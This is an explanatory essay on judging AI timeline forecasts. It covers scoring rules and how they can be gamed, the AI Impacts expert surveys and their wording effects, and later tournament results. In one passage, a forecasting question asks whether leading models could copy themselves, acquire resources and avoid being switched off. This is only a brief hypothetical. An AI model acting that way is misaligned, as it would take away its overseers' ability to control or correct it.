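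The Brier score catches the difference because it is the sum of two parts. One measures calibration. The other, called refinement, measures how mixed the outcomes are among events that received the same probability. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate this with a place where it rains every other day:

| Forecast | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
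| 75% on wet days, 25% on dry days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The middle forecaster is badly calibrated but far more useful than the one who always says 50%. Listeners can correct calibration errors themselves by treating a forecaster's next 70% as 40% if events she rated at 70% have happened only 40% of the time. Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, this correction removes the calibration error without losing what the forecaster knows. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends the result to a wide class of proper scoring rules. But few people who predict AI timelines have enough resolved predictions to estimate the correction.

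A forecaster can appear calibrated without knowing the base rate. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that someone who partly randomizes her forecasts can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever happens.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how to fool a simpler test, which compares a forecaster's average probability with the share of events that happen. The forecaster starts by saying 50%. After that, she says 100% whenever her probabilities so far add up to less than the number of events that have happened, and 0% whenever they add up to more. After each outcome, the two totals differ by half an event. After 100 questions, her average forecast is therefore within half a percentage point of the true frequency, even though she knows nothing about the questions. If she is unlucky, every forecast after the first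 will be completely wrong, and her Brier score will be close to 1, the worst possible.

Olszewski and Sandroni then prove a much more general result. If a test uses only the forecasts made so far and what has happened, and almost always passes someone who knows the true odds, then an ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can also pass it almost every time by choosing a strategy at random. Collecting more data doesn't prevent this.

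One solution is to require a complete theory at the start, including what the forecaster would predict after every possible series of events. In 2027, for example, an AI forecaster might have to state what probability she would give to AGI by 2032 if progress stalled in 2028, and if it didn't. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that ignorant forecasters can't reliably pass, but few experts could supply a complete theory.

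These theorems are about pass-or-fail tests of expertise. Comparing forecasters who answer the same questions still makes sense, because someone who knows the true odds has the best expected score under any proper rule. But the theorems are a good reason not to certify people as experts for meeting a fixed standard. A fixed Brier score is also a poor standard because scores depend on how hard the questions are. Even a perfect forecaster would average about 0.25 on coin flips, while almost anyone can do better on easy questions. Tournament researchers often deal with this by comparing each forecaster's score with other people's scores on the same question.

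### First prizes undo honest scoring

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters care about the score itself. If only the winner gets a prize, they care about finishing first. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) show that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically push their probabilities toward 0% or 100%.

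Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two competing forecasters. One thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she dishonestly reports 95%, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

Andrew Landgraf thought this way when he won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, run by the data science company Kaggle. He told Kaggle that he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then looked for the entry with the highest chance of finishing in the top five, the places that won prizes.

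Organizers could avoid the problem by paying everyone according to their score, but a single large prize is simpler to run and attracts more attention. Witkowski and colleagues propose keeping the single prize and awarding it by lottery. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is:

> 1/n + 1/n × (her score − the average score of the others)

Here the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. In the earlier example, honesty is now slightly better for the first forecaster, who has a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that a contest must include some randomness for honesty to always be strictly the best strategy.

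This lottery barely rewards skill. With 100 forecasters, even a perfect one has at most a 2% chance of winning. A second version runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this version guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about the others.

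AI milestones rarely meet that condition. If AI starts writing excellent software in 2027, people will expect it to do better research in 2028, and the yearly questions about a single date are even more closely related. The first lottery still works when events are related, so it is the safer choice for AI timelines. Because it is bad at picking the best forecaster, an organizer might use it to award the money but also publish everyone's scores. That would restore some of the incentive to exaggerate if forecasters cared more about topping the published list than about winning the prize.

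### A scoring rule can't make anyone answer

Experts can avoid a bad score by never giving a probability, and some payment schemes even discourage them from taking part. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), Kilgour and Gerchak design payments based on how each forecaster's score compares with the average of the others' scores. Without a subsidy, the winners' gains come from the losers, so a forecaster who expects to score below average would do better not to participate.

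**Scoring a blank as the crowd's forecast.** Cultivate Labs, which runs the software behind several forecasting sites, compares each forecaster's score with the median score on each day she has a forecast. Days she leaves blank count as zero, as if she had matched the median. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, found that this can reward forecasters for leaving days blank, though it seems fair to people who join late or skip unfamiliar topics. In their example, two people wrongly give an event a 25% chance. One does so on both days of a two-day question and gets a penalty of 0.50. The other answers only on the second day, when the event should be easier to predict, and gets a penalty of 0.25.

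Under this rule, forecasters should answer only if they expect to beat the crowd. That is useful for a website that wants accurate forecasts, but much less useful for finding out whether famous AI experts can forecast well. Experts who privately doubt that they can are able to leave the question blank and receive an average score.

Schuler and colleagues would instead give a blank the worst possible score, 2 on their scale. Even someone with no idea could then improve her score to 0.5 by saying 50%. This gives people who have already joined a tournament a strong incentive to answer, but an executive can avoid the penalty by not joining. The penalty also hides useful information, because the choice of which questions to skip can be a sign of skill, as Atanasov and Himmelstein note.

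Metaculus has based prizes partly on "question coverage", the number of days on which each person had an active forecast. A flat fee for taking part is simpler and doesn't affect honesty, because forecasters receive it whatever probabilities they give. For example, an organizer could pay $100 for a full set of four yearly probabilities and subtract $20 times the total score. A would receive $91.20, B would receive $80, and nobody could receive less than $20.

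This could work well for graduate students and professional forecasters. It would do little to motivate the head of an AI company, who might lose far more than $100 if a published date upset investors. Fees also attract people who will type in anything to get paid, although the deduction gives them some reason to think first.

A newspaper could ask the same 20 AI executives and researchers for yearly probabilities every January, and print all 20 names with "declined" next to those who didn't answer. Of the three approaches, publishing refusals seems the most likely to affect people who care more about their reputation than about small payments. It would also let readers see who answers when forecasts are fashionable and stops answering after a wrong one.

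Publishing refusals has drawbacks too. If 18 of the 20 experts declined, none of them would be embarrassed, so the newspaper would need to persuade several well-known people to answer before it printed the first list. Some experts would answer only to stay off the list of refusals, and might copy the latest Metaculus forecast. Others have good reasons to decline, such as an employer's rules or a fear of encouraging a race, and the newspaper should print any reason they give.

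Someone who says it is too early to predict AGI could commit to a date by which they will make a prediction. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a test in which experts must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp, testable prediction. The paper proves that informed experts can pass the test and ignorant ones can't cheat it, provided that the expert's theory is of a kind that can be learned from data. Theories about AGI may not meet that condition, but if a forecaster declines to make a prediction, a newspaper could still ask when they will know enough to make one.

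## How much does the wording of a survey change the date experts give?

Many experts who would never volunteer a date for human-level AI will give one when asked in a survey. The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest wave had 1,580 respondents, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In the larger 2023 wave, researchers from the same pool gave even odds of AI outdoing people at everything by 2040, 2057 or 2116, depending on the wording of the question.

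### How the 2023 survey worked

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and her co-authors tried to contact everyone who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They wrote to around 20,000 people and paid respondents $50 each, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to accept. About 15% (2,778 people) took part, and 95% of them finished the survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025, two years after collecting the answers.

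A 15% response rate leaves room for bias, but the biases the researchers could measure were small. For example, people who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who did expected human-level AI sooner than respondents who took theirs in North America. A fully representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a date and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The researchers fitted each person's three points with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and has a long tail of late dates. They then averaged everyone's curves, and the headline date was the year in which the average reached 50%.

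The date at which the average forecast reaches 50% can differ from every respondent's own 50% date. If half the respondents gave an event a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave it 10%, the average would be 50%, although no respondent thought the odds were even. Gamma curves also approach 100% over time, so they can't represent the forecast of someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the event will never happen.

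### Every task, or every occupation?

Some respondents, chosen at random, estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were asked to ignore jobs like jury service, where being human matters in itself, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

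An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of simpler ones, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a forum post about the discrepancy, Grace originally intended "task" to be broad enough to include whole occupations. But in all three waves, respondents put full automation more than 60 years later:

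| Wave | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the other, so a few unusual answers are unlikely to explain the gap.

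Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", such as a world war. This can't account for much of the gap. The HLMI group gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which suggests roughly 30% by 2037, while the full-automation group gave only 10% by 2037. Fear of disruption would explain that difference only if respondents thought there was about a two-in-three chance that a disaster would stop AI progress within 14 years.

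The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before estimating full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when machines could do it. Someone who has just said that machines won't make good priests until 2150 can't consistently say that they will do every job by 2050. The HLMI group wasn't asked to think of a hardest case, and may have pictured a very capable computer without considering every task.

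Respondents may also have missed the instruction about feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a world where nobody has a job, which could take decades longer to reach than building the machines. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their review of AGI forecasts when they say the full-automation date requires "economic deployment". A busy researcher answering a 15-minute survey could easily make it too.

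The curve fitting may have widened the gap further. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years were usually asked about years no more than 50 years away, which in 2023 meant no later than 2073. For these respondents, any date around 2116 is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

Analysts can get quite different results from the same answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and suggests summarizing the answers as a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Averaging the two published curves would give less than 75% for 2103, because the full-automation curve is still below 50% that year and the other can't exceed 100%.

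Even the label "HLMI" can mislead, because surveys define it differently. In an earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) used it for a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. This is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone, so a chart that compares HLMI dates from the two surveys compares different events.

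### Naming a year or naming a probability

The researchers also varied how respondents gave their forecasts. Half of them said in how many years HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Someone with a clear probability distribution in mind for when HLMI will arrive would describe the same curve either way.

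In practice, the fixed-years format produced later dates in all three waves. In 2023 it put even odds of HLMI 34 years away, twice as far as the 17 years from the fixed-probabilities format. The survey contained a third route to a date as well. Respondents estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it, and the researchers projected that pace forward. Together, these methods give five very different answers:

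| Method | Years from 2023 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 17 | 2040 |
| Projection from progress so far in one area | 19 | 2042 |
| HLMI, both formats combined | 24 | 2047 |
| HLMI, fixed years | 34 | 2057 |
| Full automation, both formats combined | 93 | 2116 |

The widely quoted date of 2047 is therefore a blend of 2040 and 2057, and it would have been different if more people had received one format than the other.

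The difference may arise because people who have little idea what to say choose round numbers. A respondent might write 10, 20 and 50 in the three boxes under either format. In the fixed-years format, those answers mean a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 50% within 50. In the fixed-probabilities format, they mean a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, so the date for a 50% chance is 30 years earlier.

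The two formats also involve different assumptions. A respondent who has to name the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely has to accept that it will become that likely at some point, whereas one who has to give a probability for ten years from now can say 2% without considering when it would reach 90%. Either format could distort people's real views, and many respondents may not have had a settled view. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

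Nobody can tell yet which format is more accurate for HLMI, because HLMI has not arrived. Respondents also gave dates for nearer-term milestones in both formats, and the anonymized answers are public, so researchers could run a partial test by checking which format was more accurate for the milestones AI has since reached. But if AI has progressed faster than most people expected, the format with earlier dates will score better whether or not it leads to better judgment. A fairer test would compare how well each format predicted the order in which AI reached the milestones.

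Wording matters less when measuring changes over time, as long as it stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the date researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. Even the question format that produced later dates gave 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but they have little idea whether 2040 or 2057 is closer to what researchers expect.

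### How the shorter forecasts have fared

The 2023 survey covered 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to winning a mathematics competition. Each respondent was asked about four of them, which gave about 250 estimates per task. The combined forecast gave 33 of the 39 at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. In that forecast, building a payment website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help were both at least 50% likely by 2028. Coding agents can do both in 2026, so those two forecasts were about right or slightly too slow.

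Respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal or solve a long-standing mathematical problem in the 2040s or 2050s, about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which was an early sign that AI might get there sooner. Grace and colleagues point out that a report published only three months earlier had described AI as trailing people in competition mathematics.

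Other evidence also suggests that researchers have recently been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, though their forecasts were better than superforecasters'. The survey's respondents had already begun to correct themselves. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 waves, the average date moved one year earlier in 14 months, so the expected wait fell by more than two years.

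Levermore graded milestones from the first wave of this survey and found them about on schedule in early 2023, so researchers' predictions weren't always too late. But 15 of the 18 tasks in that wave had later dates in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 one, which looks strange after seven years of rapid progress. Part of the reason may be that the survey still included tasks that AI had arguably already done. Because the fitted curves start on the day of the survey, a task that respondents in 2016 had expected by 2021 could only get a later date in 2023, even if everyone agreed by then that AI could do it.

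Accuracy on short-term milestones may be weak evidence of who is right about HLMI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers a different survey, found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's test scores but disagree by decades about how soon good scores will lead to machines that can do everything.

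### What kind of commitment is an anonymous answer?

On average, 96% of those who saw one of the survey's main questions answered it, and 90% answered even the one skipped most often, about when machines could do an AI researcher's job. Each timeline answer includes a date and a probability, while neither Altman nor Hassabis gave both. Because the answers are anonymous, respondents can't use them to impress investors or protect a reputation.

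But anonymity also means that respondents can't be embarrassed by a bad forecast or earn credit for a good one. In its questionnaire for the previous wave, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts told people it would keep their answers anonymous and asked only for "current best guesses". Respondents received the $50 for taking part, however accurate their forecasts were. Publishing the names wouldn't help much, since four tasks per person are far too few to separate skill from luck.

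There is also no judge to decide whether the experts' answers turn out to be right. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI to do it within a year, whether or not any lab chose to try. This sensibly keeps a forecast from failing just because nobody wanted the product. But if no leading lab ever builds a robot that folds laundry, people can still disagree about whether one could have. The same problem applies to HLMI and full automation, where someone would have to decide what machines could do in thousands of jobs that people still held.

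Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn’t a great guide*, report that Grace herself treats such guesses as only weak evidence. But the guesses do show that AI researchers as a group are very uncertain, which a reader who heard only the most confident people on either side wouldn't know.

### When the format changes a risk 750,000-fold

Answer formats can have a far larger effect on small probabilities. Grace and colleagues recount that Karger and others at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster from AI, as part of the 2023 report on the institute's forecasting tournament. Those who saw sample odds of rare events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who didn't. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025),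 a forum post criticizing the wording of the institute's later panel, puts the difference at a factor of 750,000, which would turn 5% into 1 in 15 million.

People without much practice in probability may use "5%" to mean "unlikely, but worth mentioning". When they see that the chance of being struck by lightning is one in many thousands, they realize they can give much smaller answers. But the examples could also push their answers too low by suggesting that AI belongs with freak accidents. The experiment shows that at least one set of answers was badly wrong, but not which one.

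This matters for the Expert Survey because its best-known result is a median 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. Four versions of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%, which suggests that small changes in wording have little effect. But none of the published versions includes examples of rare events, so they can't show how such examples would affect the answers. AI researchers work with numbers and may be harder to sway than the public. Those who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher probabilities, whereas one would expect lower ones if the 5% were just the result of not having thought much about the risk.

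Timeline forecasts are also sensitive to the answer format at their early end. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely by the end of next year might write 1% in one format and 0.01% in another. The difference hardly affects the median, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to prepare an emergency plan and to a forecaster graded with a logarithmic score.

### Writing a better question

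Survey writers can't remove wording effects by being careful. Grace's team tested its questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, and the 69-year gap remained. Survey writers can more realistically measure the effects and publish them, by giving different wordings to random groups, as Grace's team did, and reporting "2040 or 2057, depending on the format" instead of only "2047". A survey that uses a single wording may look more precise only because readers can't see how much the answer depends on the wording.

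Online surveys could also show respondents what their answers imply. Someone who enters 10%, 20% and 50% for the three fixed years could see the message "You think there is an even chance that this will take more than 50 years. Is that right?" and change the numbers if it isn't. A third random group could answer both the HLMI and full-automation questions and explain any gap between the two dates. Some would probably change one date to match the other, and it would be useful to know which one.

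Survey writers should offer dates late enough to cover most people's medians, with a separate box for "never", so that analysts don't have to rely on a fitted curve to estimate answers for the next century. For very small probabilities, they should let people answer in odds such as "1 in 10,000", and test the question with and without examples. They should also keep the wording the same between waves. Other researchers changed many of the questions in a 2019 follow-up, according to AI Impacts, which makes it hard to tell changes of opinion from changes of wording. If a question needs fixing, survey writers can give half of the next sample the old version and half the new one.

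The biggest improvement would be to ask about things that people will be able to observe. For truck driving, the survey asked when machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people. A checkable version might be:

> What is the probability that, by the end of 2028, 2032, 2040, 2060 and 2100, a company will have completed 10,000 paid freight trips of at least 200 miles on American public roads within a single year, with nobody in the truck and nobody steering it remotely? The answer will be based on the federal road safety regulator's published figures. If the regulator publishes none, an accounting firm named in advance will inspect the companies' records.

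This version leaves out cost, and a change in the law could delay the outcome it asks about, so it doesn't replace the question about feasibility. A survey could ask both and use the answers about freight trips to find out which researchers and which formats deserve more trust on questions nobody can check yet.

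## What did forecasting tournaments on AI find when the answers came in?

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same checkable questions, and the most accurate earn rewards. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Both the experts and the superforecasters (people with top records in earlier geopolitical tournaments) had underestimated AI progress.

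### How the XPT worked

The tournament had 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reverses the two group sizes, but the tournament's full report lists 80 experts, 32 of them in AI.

Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters and revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone answered the questions about human extinction and other catastrophes, along with a random selection of shorter-term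 questions.

The institute set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, to be paid for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. It also gave prizes for written reasons that helped others forecast better. Participants in an ordinary contest have a reason to keep what they know from their rivals, and these prizes gave them a reason to share it. Participants wrote more than five million words.

The experts were volunteers willing to spend four months on the project, so they may not be typical of their fields. About half of them dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger considered this a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but a smaller one for the forecasts.

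### The AI results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
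| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three test scores, the percentage is presumably the probability that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. An unbiased forecaster would average 50%, since half of the results should exceed her median forecast. The experts, at 43.5%, therefore only slightly underestimated the QuALITY score, while the superforecasters, at 7.2%, badly underestimated the MMLU score.

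The Olympiad question, which Yudkowsky and Christiano had also bet on, had a yes-or-no answer. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had thought this almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had, so the result is fairly good evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. All four results probably had the same cause, the rapid improvement of large language models, so the other three add much less evidence than three independent results would.

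### Why the two groups tied overall

Across the 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between 50th and 43rd place in a field of 100. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but their larger errors on climate technology cancelled out that advantage. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the climate experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

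In both fields, the experts expected more from their technology than the superforecasters did, which proved more accurate for AI and less accurate for carbon capture. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or they may just have been enthusiasts whose field happened to boom. Four AI results are too few to show which. Choosing questions after the results are known could also mislead, because the Olympiad result favors the experts and the hydrogen result favors the superforecasters.

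Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Tournaments should always include such formulas, because an expert who can't beat them hasn't yet shown any special insight.

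Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average participant to about the 84th percentile. Pooling works because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If three people predict test scores of 50, 70 and 90 and the real score is 72, they are wrong by an average of 14 points, but their median is wrong by only 2. Pooling can't fix a mistake that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, as most participants did with AI. Even the pooled forecasts did not beat the formula that continued the trend.

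### Can a good record show who is right about AI risk?

The institute wanted to know whether short-term accuracy could show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Short-term accuracy gave little reason to favor either view, because its correlations with beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

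This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-term questions. Most participants were fairly good forecasters, so there were few large differences in skill to detect, and 38 questions on very different subjects give only a rough measure of skill. Someone's forecast of the price of hydrogen is also weak evidence of how well she understands AI.

A larger sample might not help much either, because people who disagree about the distant future often agree about the next few years. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and another thinks 0.1%, but both give an 80% chance that AI will pass a certain law exam by 2028. If AI passes, both get the same score, which doesn't help show who is right about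 extinction.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views to look for short-term questions that would divide the two sides. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group began at about 25% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics at 0.1%. Participants said how the answer to each question would change their minds. They expected even the best question to close only about one point of the 25-point gap by 2030.

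One question asked whether an independent body such as METR, which evaluates AI models, would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said a yes would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, which would still be far below the worried group's. But they gave a yes only about a 1% chance, so they expected the answer to leave their views almost unchanged.

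The arrival of AGI might not settle the argument either, because a forecaster could predict the exact year and still be badly wrong about the consequences. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed mainly about how soon this would become dangerous.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that some long-term forecasts were extreme because nobody would be around to hold the forecasters to account. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, which fits this explanation. It also fits the simpler explanation that they were sincere, since someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should give a high risk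 for 2100 and a low one for 2024. Comparing named with anonymous long-term forecasts would be a better test.

### How well did people predict 2025?

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to predict AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. These respondents expected much faster AI progress than the XPT's superforecasters did. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

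| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

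The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the FrontierMath result was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median afterward was about 10% too high, so the errors offset each other when the two groups were combined.

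The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Some respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores because a model good at hacking attracts scrutiny. When a question depends on companies' own announcements, forecasters have to predict what companies will publish as well as what AI can do.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. It grew almost fivefold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple. The question asked for annualized revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and some respondents may have confused it with the total for the year, but few of the written explanations clearly showed this mistake. The starting figure was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

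Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The ranges contained the true value 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue, so people were much too confident about revenue. The median respondent overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

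Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. They gave only 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised that too. A fourth question, about AI's power to persuade people, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, which is a risk with any forecast that relies on a company's own rating system.

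### An older tournament with the opposite mistake

Forecasters haven't always been too cautious about AI's effects outside the laboratory. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on Metaculus with 111 questions about AI progress. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

To look for bias, Prieto checked where each result fell within the range Metaculus had forecast. If Metaculus gave a 30% chance of a score below 70 and the score was 70, the result was at the 30th percentile. With unbiased forecasts, results should spread evenly from 0 to 100, and overall they did. But the even spread hid opposite errors, because Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It may also have slightly overestimated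 economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies.

Prieto doubts that some of these measures had much to do with AI. For instance, the questions on computing power included ones about the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend largely on conference deadlines.

The forecasts were also not very accurate, despite prize money. About 30% of them did no better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Having more forecasters on a question didn't help, perhaps because every question already had at least 25.

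Forecasters didn't consistently underestimate AI across the two tournaments, so people can't simply adjust every forecast upward. That would have improved the revenue forecast for 2025 but worsened the forecasts of research papers. It's also unclear whether forecasters have learned to predict benchmarks. The 2025 respondents did much better than the XPT's participants, but they were different people, already expected rapid progress, and were forecasting only one year ahead.

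### What is known about 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to submit forecasts by January 25. The survey again covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and its final results won't be known until 2026 ends.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, has already graded some separate forecasts of her own. In January 2026 she chose five kinds of task and named an easier and a harder version of each. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier version by the end of the year, and about 20% for each harder one. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reviewed them on August 13:

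| Kind of task | Easier version (80%) | Harder version (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
| Organizing events | Plan a child's party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Making videos | Coherent four-minute video: close | Festival-quality short film: not yet |
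| Designing games | Simple two-hour story game: probably done | Excellent ten-hour text game: not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal: disputed |

If Cotra's probabilities were accurate, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By August the count was roughly on track, with mathematics well ahead. Cotra felt that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. By March she had also concluded that she had been too cautious about the length of software tasks AI could complete.

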